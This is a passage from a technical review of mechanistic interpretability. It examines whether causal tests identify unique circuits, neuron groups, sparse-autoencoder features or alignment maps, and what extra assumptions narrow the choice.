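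Their own figures cast some doubt on this. Removing the smaller circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46.2 per cent, which is about chance. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. There is some evidence for a small shared core. When the search had to avoid three particular connections, it found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80 per cent, though it found good circuits for each order of the names separately.

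Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of the discovery method on the same model and task, using only settings from published implementations. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their combined connections. The circuits also succeeded on different examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not different descriptions of a single mechanism. But about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest did little better than guessing, so they can hardly represent the model's mechanism. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits. That result is harder to dismiss, but where accuracy was as high as 95 per cent, kappa depends on a small number of errors.

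Testing whether one circuit works in another's conditions is a better way to compare them than counting the connections they share, and the results don't always suggest a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for variants of one task can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on each other's variants. In those cases the model may really process the variants differently.

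### Groups of neurons in pretrained language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is the closest test of non-uniqueness at the level of neurons in pretrained models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

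The experiments used three smaller models and questions with two steps. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the model to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly by a sufficient margin, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons with large estimated or measured effects. He tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons, replacing each subset's activations at the last word with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". The answer counted as changed if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

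| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest sufficient subset | Questions with two non-overlapping sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never changed an answer. The selected groups changed the answers to 28 questions across the three models. For 17 of these questions, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer.

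Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the original difference in logits between the right answer and the intermediate one. Non-overlapping sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger difference. He chose the cutoff after seeing the Qwen results, and the high-confidence questions may differ from the rest in other ways, so this pattern needs a new test.

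The pattern arises partly because the neurons' effects roughly add up, and a subset is sufficient once its total effect exceeds the original difference in logits. If the effects added exactly, two non-overlapping subsets could both be sufficient only if all 12 neurons together had an effect more than twice that difference. The median effect of a full group was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the difference, depending on the model. Larger groups had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects, which makes alternative sufficient subsets a little easier to find than they would be if the effects added exactly. A smaller difference in logits also makes them easier to find.

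Two sufficient subsets may therefore be parts of one mechanism whose neurons all push the answer in the same direction. They may also work partly by disrupting the right answer. Inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the logit difference by a median of 85 to 92 per cent, although those activations contained no information about the relevant intermediate answer.

A separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B shows more clearly that a causal effect need not come from information about the answer. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so the preference seems to depend on their usual level of activity,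 and there is no sign that they carry information about a particular city.

These results extend only part of the toy result to real models. In three families of pretrained models, different groups of neurons can have the same causal effect. But Yavuz didn't test algorithms with intermediate variables, so the experiments don't show that several algorithms have perfect causal scores. They also can't establish uniqueness for the confident questions, because the search covered only 12 neurons at the last word and neurons outside that group might have changed the answer too.

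A wider search found that the smallest sufficient group of attention heads can be unique. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, trained from different seeds. In 2,048 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, they replaced the outputs of selected heads at the last word of one prompt with those from the other. In each of the five seed models, exactly one pair among the 144 heads made the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads.

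This uniqueness depends on the kind of component, the size of the group and the success threshold. A larger group that excludes the successful pair might also work. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent increased the number of heads required from two to three in some of the seed models.

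## Feature dictionaries trained or judged by causal effect

Researchers usually test the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for causal effects only after training. They can also make the effect on the network's output part of what the SAE is trained for. If the causal efficacy criterion singles out one dictionary, SAEs trained this way should agree with each other at least as well as ordinary SAEs do.

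### Two training targets

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made this comparison on GPT-2 Small. Let a be an activation, z the strengths that the SAE assigns to its dictionary entries, and â the activation it rebuilds from them. An ordinary SAE minimises

‖a − â‖² + φ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by φ, so training pushes most of them to zero.

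The end-to-end version puts â in place of a, runs the remaining layers, and minimises

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

Here y stands for the network's usual probabilities for the next word and ŷ for its probabilities after the replacement. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero only when they are the same. The network's own weights stay fixed. This objective does not require â to resemble a.

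A third version adds the squared distance between the original and the new activations at every later layer. Braun and colleagues included it because they worried that an SAE trained only on the output might exploit parts of the later layers that the network normally doesn't use.

They then compared three SAEs that disturbed the network's predictions about equally. The last column shows how much each SAE raised GPT-2's prediction loss above its normal value of about 3.14.

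| Training target | Entries active at once | Entries in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active entries for the same result, which implies that many of them encode details of the activations that hardly affect the output. By this measure, training for causal effect is better.

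SAEs trained only on the network's output learned quite different directions from different seeds. Ordinary SAEs learned similar directions from two seeds, as did SAEs trained on both the output and the later activations. The output-only SAEs also changed the activations in later layers much more, although the final predictions were nearly the same. Braun and colleagues conclude that many different sets of features can produce the same output through different paths in the network.

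### Why the output alone allows more dictionaries

Any dictionary that rebuilds the activations perfectly also preserves the output perfectly, because the later layers receive the same input, but a dictionary can preserve the output perfectly without rebuilding the activations perfectly.

The network with three hidden units from the discussion of linear maps shows what can happen. It turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose an SAE has a single dictionary entry, a direction of length 1, and x is 5. If we ignore the slight shrinking that the penalty on strengths causes, the three objectives lead to three different directions:

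| Training target | Direction | Strength | Rebuilt activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 7.07 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The output | (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 2.24 | (0, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The output and later activations | (0, 0, 1) | 5 | (0, 0, 5) | 5 |

Many directions would preserve the output exactly, and the penalty is lowest for the one that needs the least strength. That direction relies mostly on h₂, because a small change there has a large effect. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by using h₂, even though h₂ is zero for every real input.

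For the last row, suppose the next layer stores 2h₂ and h₃ separately before the output adds them. The real activation gives (0, 5) in that layer, but the direction in the middle row gives (4, 1), so a penalty on later activations rules it out. The dictionary still omits the first unit, which no later layer uses.

In this network each objective has a single best direction, so training runs with different seeds should find the same direction for a given objective. When later layers are nonlinear, more than one direction can be best. If the output were the larger of h₂ and h₃, the directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would both preserve it with a strength of 5, and no direction could preserve it with a lower strength. Training to preserve the output could end at either, depending on where it started, while an SAE trained to rebuild the activations would still learn (1, 0, 1)/√2.

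Real SAEs always make some errors, so this argument doesn't prove that training on the output must give less stable dictionaries. But it agrees with what Braun and colleagues measured in the later layers. It also means that unstable dictionaries can still meet the causal efficacy criterion, because both directions in the example with a tie control the output completely.

### How many features two seeds share

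Ordinary SAEs aren't always as similar to each other as the ones Braun and colleagues compared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features to reconstruct the same activations from an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features.

Paulo and Belrose use a strict rule for counting a feature as "shared" by two SAEs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it in an activation, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds when rebuilding the activation. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, maximising the total cosine similarity each time. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Braun and colleagues instead matched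 each decoder direction to the most similar one in the other dictionary, which allows several features to have the same partner.

| | Braun and colleagues, ordinary SAEs | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B |
| Activations | Residual stream | Output of an MLP |
| Dictionary | 46,080 entries, about 26,000 in use | 131,000 entries |
| Limit on active entries | Penalty on total strength | Only the k strongest stay active (TopK) |
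| Comparison | Most similar direction | One-to-one partner, two cosines of at least 0.7 |
| Result | Similar directions | 30 per cent shared |

The pairing method probably explains little of the difference, because Paulo and Belrose found that it paired most features with their nearest neighbour anyway. Dictionary size and architecture matter more. In their experiments, larger dictionaries shared fewer features, as did TopK SAEs that kept more entries active, while longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength shared more features than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries trained with this kind of penalty had reported that over 90 per cent of features were shared.

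Training more SAEs continued to produce new features. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia 160M from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one 32,768-entry dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Not all of these features were noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched with it in another dictionary was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space, not as a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

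Other measures give very different numbers. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations, given suitable design choices. This is an average correlation between paired directions, so it doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the features would pass a threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that dictionaries can look fairly stable while the strengths assigned to their entries do not, so two SAEs describe the same input differently. Stability also depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it rose with more training when 64 or 128 entries were active at once, but stayed near zero with 256.

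SAEs can also have similar effects on the network without having similar features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, the predictions were very close, and 29 per cent of the features matched.

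Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will converge as the data grow, under several assumptions, including that all dictionaries that minimise the training objective contain the same features, apart from their order. More data can therefore help training find a unique dictionary only if one already exists.

### Dictionaries with random parts

If several dictionaries do equally well on a test, perhaps one that has learned very little would too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with SAEs whose directions had to stay at or near their random starting points. They judged them on four measures:

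- explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE rebuilds;
- interpretability, the accuracy with which a language model predicts a feature's activity from a short description;
- probing, the accuracy of the single most relevant feature at detecting a concept such as positive sentiment;
- causal editing, the average of the cause and isolation scores on the RAVEL test, which swaps one attribute of a city and checks that the others stay the same.

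The table gives three of these for one kind of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active entries. With each successive row, the directions can turn further from their random starting points.

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
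| No limit (ordinary training) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The SAE with a limit of 37 degrees edited attributes about as well as the ordinary SAE. Their scores differed by 0.008, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.04 to 0.05. Interpretability was also close, at 0.88 against 0.90. Another baseline, which kept the encoder vectors random and trained the decoder directions, scored 0.641 on causal editing.

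The tie is less damaging than the word "random" suggests. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any direction chosen in advance, and turning it by 37 degrees can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of containing a direction within 37 degrees of a given feature's. That is true of the random starting directions, but a turn of 37 degrees still leaves plenty of room for learning. When they allowed no turn at all, the causal editing score fell to 0.562, so completely fixed directions did not match ordinary training on this test.

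Another reason the score reveals little about individual features is that the test can swap thousands of them at once. The RAVEL test for SAEs trains a mask to select which features to swap, using the model's answers as the target. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on three SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. The masks selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features to change a city's country, so even the smallest selection contained more directions than the layer has dimensions. When the search can combine that many features, different dictionaries can easily support the same edit.

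In other layers and models, the ordinary SAE and the baselines may have tied only because the edits failed. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which average to 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.491 to 0.509. Scores on Llama-3-8B were similarly low.

If a trained dictionary only ties with a baseline, its score isn't evidence that it is better than the baseline. If directions that must stay near random ones can reach a causal editing score of 0.72, that score doesn't prove that training found the model's own variables. But a tie doesn't show that the trained features are arbitrary either, because a test can be too insensitive to detect a real difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that the standard measures of SAE quality are noisier, and worse at telling SAEs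 apart, than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Their experiment on synthetic data is more direct evidence about feature recovery, because the true features are known. Three of the four kinds of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, so an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. The fourth kind, TopK SAEs, did much better.

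### Trained dictionaries on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the two groups of SAEs got similar scores for reconstruction and for how well automatic descriptions fitted their features.

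These features may be real, because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and an SAE can learn to detect those patterns. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector instead, the descriptions performed at about chance level.

The trained models differed from the random ones in the variety of words that activated a feature. In trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, while in random models they mostly stayed specific to one or a few words. Features can therefore get high interpretability scores even when they reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

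The usual causal check isn't much help here. It measures how much the model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, but a random model's predictions are very poor to begin with.

### Steering with single features

Researchers who defend SAEs often point to steering, where a feature has to be useful by itself or in a small group. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple methods steered language models better than SAE features did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform those simple methods. It treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. On that view, a good steering result shows that the dictionary contains a useful direction, but not that its entries are the model's own variables. Such a result therefore doesn't answer Korznikov and colleagues, or show that training with another seed would produce the same direction.

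An SAE's random seed can greatly affect steering results. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 SAEs by how much of a lost measurement their features could restore. All 15 beat a random direction, which restored 13.4 per cent, so the dictionaries contained causally relevant directions. Only two beat the average difference between two groups of activations, which restored 64.3 per cent, and the best SAE restored 74.7 per cent. Among SAEs of the same size and sparsity, changing the seed alone changed the share restored by up to 18.4 points, more than the best SAE's lead over the average difference. A steering result from a single seed is therefore weak evidence for or against SAEs in general.

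A feature's effect can also change with the context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature on many prompts and recorded the change in the logits each time. The changes rarely lined up along one direction. Features involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that varied along a few directions. For features involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt, the effects were mostly scattered.

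This is what we would expect of a feature that helps to copy a word, since the right output depends on which word the prompt contains. Such a feature may serve the same function every time but affect the output differently each time, so a rule that keeps only features with a constant effect would discard it. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and causally important without providing a stable direction for steering.

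### Removing matched features

If two SAEs contain the same feature, removing it from either should change the network in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired each feature with its closest match in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs.

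For each pair, Li removed the first feature and recorded the change in the model's output, then restored it and removed the matching feature using the other SAE. The pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

| Model and layer (of 12) | Dictionary entries | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
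| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. These controls show that the test isn't lenient, but they are easy to beat, since a learned direction rarely lies close to a random direction or to an unrelated feature's direction.

With dictionaries of the same size, the pass rate in DINOv2 rose from 12 per cent in layer 6 to 41 per cent in layer 11, the setting Li had used to develop the test. Most of the disagreement was already present where Li made the edit. In layer 6, comparing what the two features added to the activations there predicted the outcome for all but 34 of the 2,560 pairs. The gap between the layers may also partly reflect small differences growing on their way to the output, because a change in layer 6 passes through six more layers and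 a change in layer 11 through only one.

Depth may not be the cause either, because the pass rate was also lower where more features were active. The SAEs in layer 6 had 552 features active at once on average, compared with 223 for SigLIP and 76 for the smaller dictionaries in layer 11. Two layers of one model are also too few to establish a trend, and the test included no language models.

Li's measure of disagreement at the edited layer shows why similar directions aren't enough:

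error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the features' strengths agree from one part of an image to another, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If all three are 1, the error is 0. Li's limit is 0.25.

Suppose two features are always active together and equally strong, so that ρ and r are 1, but their directions have a cosine c of 0.7. The error is then 0.6, and the best ratio of strengths only lowers it to 0.51. A pair can stay within the limit only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features can therefore meet Paulo and Belrose's standard for being shared and still make clearly different contributions to the layer. Features with identical directions can also exceed the limit. If they are equally strong overall but ρ is 0.8, their error is 0.4.

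The results suggest that such differences usually affect the output of the later layers, though in principle they need not. Almost every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. Agreement at the edited layer doesn't guarantee agreement at the output either. One pair had an error of only 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images.

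Some features had the same effect in every dictionary, so the choice of seed makes little difference for these features, at least. Of the 640 features that Li sampled in each setting, 50 passed the test with their matches in all four other SAEs in layer 6 of DINOv2, 211 in SigLIP, and 368 in the smaller dictionaries in layer 11.

A feature that fails might still be present in the other dictionary, split into several parts. Li checked this by fitting a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features to what the first feature added. In layer 6, this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345. Among pairs where either cosine was 0.7 or lower, the weighted sum succeeded at most 11 times in any of the three main settings. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds occupy similar subspaces, but a shared subspace evidently doesn't ensure that one dictionary can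 reproduce the removal of another's feature. The two SAEs may use the same region of activation space but divide it differently from one input to the next.

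## Extra assumptions that narrow the choice

Several decompositions pass the causal tests, so choosing one requires further assumptions. Some of these assumptions are themselves causal, meaning that an intervention on the network could show them to be false. Others are preferences for one kind of description over another, which no experiment on the network could refute.

### Restricting the alignment map

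The most common assumption limits which alignment maps a researcher may use. Sutter and colleagues trace these limits to three hypotheses about how networks store information: in single neurons, in linear subspaces, or in an arbitrary nonlinear form. All three have some support. Researchers have found single neurons with recognisable roles, although most of the evidence for the first hypothesis is indirect. Many methods for detecting and erasing concepts rely on linear subspaces. Other studies have found concepts stored nonlinearly.

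The limits differ greatly in how much freedom they leave. In a layer of 768 units, a neurons-only rule leaves a finite number of ways to assign units to variables. A rotation has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 independent angles, and an invertible linear map has 768² = 589,824 free parameters. A reversible network can have any number of parameters. These counts overstate the practical differences because many of the parameters, such as the angles inside a single variable's subspace, never affect a test's result.

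Even the neurons-only rule left many perfect mappings in small networks, and general linear maps make parasite features easier to construct than rotations do.

When a search over rotations fails, the causal result doesn't show whether the algorithm is wrong or the network stores its variables in a form that rotations can't reach. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend choosing maps case by case, and using linear ones where there is reason to believe that the features are linear. Evidence for that belief about how the network encodes information has to come from outside the search.

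### The price of complexity

Instead of excluding complicated maps, a researcher could make them pay for their complexity:

score = IIA − λ × complexity

Suppose a rotation has a complexity of 1 and an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90 per cent, while a reversible network has a complexity of 5 and an IIA of 100 per cent. The rotation scores higher if the penalty λ is above 2.5 percentage points per unit of complexity, and lower if λ is below that. The behaviour of the network being studied doesn't determine λ, or whether complexity should mean the number of layers in the map, their width or the number of parameters.

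As Sutter and colleagues point out, researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never settled it. Their proposals included control tasks, reporting accuracy at every level of complexity, and choosing the probe with the minimum description length. The last proposal seems to provide a way to weigh a map's complexity against its errors, because it measures both in bits. It adds the bits needed to specify the map to the bits needed to list its errors, then selects the map with the smallest total.

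However, which map wins can depend on how many interventions the researcher runs. Suppose a simple map makes the wrong prediction for 10 per cent of interventions, while a complex one makes no errors but takes a million more bits to specify. Listing the simple map's errors takes about 0.47 bits per intervention, so the simple map has the shorter total description after a million interventions, but the complex one does after ten million. Letting the choice depend on the amount of data is reasonable when data are scarce, since more data can justify a more detailed theory. But a researcher can run almost unlimited interventions on a network, so the more accurate map will eventually win however complicated it is. The number of bits a map takes also depends on the language used to specify it.

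A complexity penalty expresses a preference for simpler maps, not a causal claim. It can rank maps once someone has chosen how to measure complexity and how heavily to penalize it, but it can't show that those choices were right.

### Testing on different inputs

Requiring a map to work on inputs it wasn't trained on rules out maps that have only memorised their examples. In the test with new names, this requirement separated a trained language model from an untrained one. The requirement is partly causal, because it assumes that the network uses the same mechanism for the new inputs, and interventions on those inputs can show that it doesn't.

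Several maps can still pass a test on new inputs. Some give the same results on every input, such as two maps that differ only by a rotation inside one variable's subspace. Others combine directions that the network really has, so the combination also works on new inputs. A map may also pass because the new inputs resemble the old ones in exactly the respect that matters.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three conditions was true half the time. They searched for the final answer in an early part of the computation and found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78. They then linked every pair of inputs for which swaps in both directions had the predicted effect, and looked for large groups of inputs in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs were linked.

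The inputs separated into two groups. In one group "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was o₃. In the other it was true, so the answer was always "true". The alignment worked within each group but often failed between them, which suggests that it had found o₃ rather than the answer. The score fits this explanation, because swapping only o₃ gives the wrong result when o₃ is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂". This happens for 3/16 of random pairs, so the expected IIA is about 0.81.

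This alignment would have looked nearly perfect if tested only on new inputs from one group. A criterion that calls for testing on different inputs must therefore specify how the inputs should differ. Li and colleagues use the failures to revise the algorithm, adding "o₁ and o₂" as a variable, and then repeat the procedure. Choosing inputs by whether an explanation works for them is risky, because almost any explanation works for some inputs. To guard against this, the team trains a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

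### Interventions on hidden factors

Causal representation learning aims to recover the hidden factors behind data, such as the positions of the objects shown in an image. Some of its theorems guarantee that the recovered factors match the true ones except possibly in order and scale, which rules out rotations and any other mixing of the factors.

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove that data from interventions can determine hidden factors up to order and scale, and also which factors influence which, under certain assumptions. The factors Z₁ to Z_d influence one another without cycles, and each is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. The researcher observes only X = GZ, where G is an unknown matrix that loses no information and stays the same across interventions. The researcher has ordinary data as well as data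 from interventions on each factor separately. Each intervention is "perfect", meaning that it cuts a factor off from its causes but lets it keep varying. The researcher doesn't need to know which factor each intervention targeted.

If even one factor has no intervention, uniqueness can fail. In the paper's example,

Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁ and Z₂ = ε₂

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with a variance of 1. Substituting gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. A rival model can therefore treat ε₁ and ε₂ themselves as the hidden factors, with no influence between them. An intervention that changes the variance of Z₂ has the same effect in both models. A perfect intervention on Z₁ would distinguish them. Afterwards, the variance of X₁ would exceed that of X₂ by 3 in the original model and by 7 in the rival, whatever the new variance of Z₁.

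The reason interventions help is easiest to see when they hold a factor constant. With two factors, fixing Z₁ leaves only Z₂ to vary, so the observed points lie on a straight line. The only weighted sum of X₁ and X₂ that stays constant along this line is Z₁, up to scale. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses geometric patterns like this one to recover factors up to order and scale, without assuming anything about how the factors are distributed or depend on one another.

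Later work relaxes other conditions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) extends the result of Squires and colleagues to nonlinear mixing. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) allows each intervention to change several factors at once, if the interventions are diverse enough. If the interventions only change how a factor depends on its causes, without removing the dependence, its method recovers each factor only mixed with the factors that influence it.

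### Who defines the intervention?

These theorems don't transfer directly to the inside of a neural network. Squires and colleagues use the example of a cell, where the hidden factors might be protein concentrations and each intervention exposes the cell to a different small molecule. A selective molecule disrupts one mechanism in the cell, whether or not a biologist has chosen variables to describe it. But in a network, the analyst's alignment map determines what an intervention changes and what it holds fixed.

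In the plane with coordinates r₁ and r₂, one researcher might hold r₁ constant while varying r₂, and another might hold r₁ + r₂ constant while varying r₁ − r₂. If both apply the straight-line argument to the resulting activations, the first will recover r₁ and the second r₁ + r₂. Both answers are correct, but each researcher has only recovered the variable they held constant.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) analyse this circularity in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* In the opening dialogue, one speaker is sure that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. The other sets B to 5, and A changes. The first replies that this was also an intervention on A. If we treat any unexpected change in A as proof that the experimenter performed the wrong intervention, the prediction can't fail. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we use a model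 to decide which actions count as which interventions, every model that fits the data collected without intervening also counts as right about interventions.

The way to avoid this problem is to decide what counts as an intervention by a standard that doesn't depend on the model. But different standards can lead to different conclusions about whether a causal claim is correct. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a person can stand at any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions bring a reward and one brings a penalty. "Going left brings a reward two times in three" is correct if going left means choosing a left position at random, but wrong if it means walking to the nearest left position, which brings the penalty. They conclude that there is no unique causal representation, and that researchers should say which further properties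 they want a representation to have.

The theorems assume a lot even in their original setting. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) acknowledges that a researcher with data from interventions on every hidden factor already knows something about those factors.

Changes to a network's input are closer to naturally occurring interventions. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. Because these causal changes act on the text, they can show that the activations respond to sentiment separately from topic. Showing that later layers use sentiment as a separate variable would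 require a further intervention inside the network.

### Sparse activations and sparse connections

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) narrow the choice by assuming that few features are active at once. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular axes and are never active together, so every activation is on one axis or the other. The point (1, 0) has a total strength (the sum of its coordinates' absolute values) of 1 on these axes and 1.41 on the diagonals, so a penalty on total strength is lower for the original axes. The penalty doesn't determine the order of the axes, and their scale is set by convention. If the activations form a round Gaussian cloud, the average total strength is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes, so the penalty doesn't narrow the choice.

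The preference for sparse axes is based on the statistics of the activations, so replacing all the later layers would change every feature's effect but not which axes are sparsest. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a sparse dictionary as evidence for one possible basis, which doesn't show that the basis is unique.

The assumption that connections between layers are sparse is more closely tied to causal effects. If one unit in the next layer depends on r₁ and another depends on r₂, using r₁ and r₂ as the features gives two connections, while using r₁ + r₂ and r₁ − r₂ gives four. Interventions can confirm that each connection has an effect, but preferring fewer connections is still an assumption about what makes a description good.

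That preference can also end in a tie. Suppose a third unit reads r₁ + r₂. The pair (r₁, r₂) needs four connections, one for each of the first two units and two for the third. The pairs (r₁, r₁ + r₂) and (r₂, r₁ + r₂) also need four, because each contains two of the three quantities the units read, and the remaining quantity is their difference. Every other pair needs more. Counting connections therefore narrows infinitely many pairs to three but leaves those three tied.

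Some researchers make the network itself sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) discusses transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, in which the remaining weights form small, readable circuits. The individual weights are then a natural set of parts to interpret, so researchers don't have to learn a decomposition or ask whether it reflects the model or the decomposition method's training objective. However, the results describe a network trained to be sparse. In ordinary dense models, individual weights often have no recognisable function even when learned combinations of them do.

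### Decomposing the weights

Activations are the results of a network's computations, while its weights help to carry them out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore decompose the weights, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into simple pieces. Each piece measures the activation along one direction and writes a proportional amount along another. The method aims for three things:

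- the pieces should add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder;
- each input should need as few pieces as possible;
- removing any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need, fully or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged.

VPD produced 38,912 pieces from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of them remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

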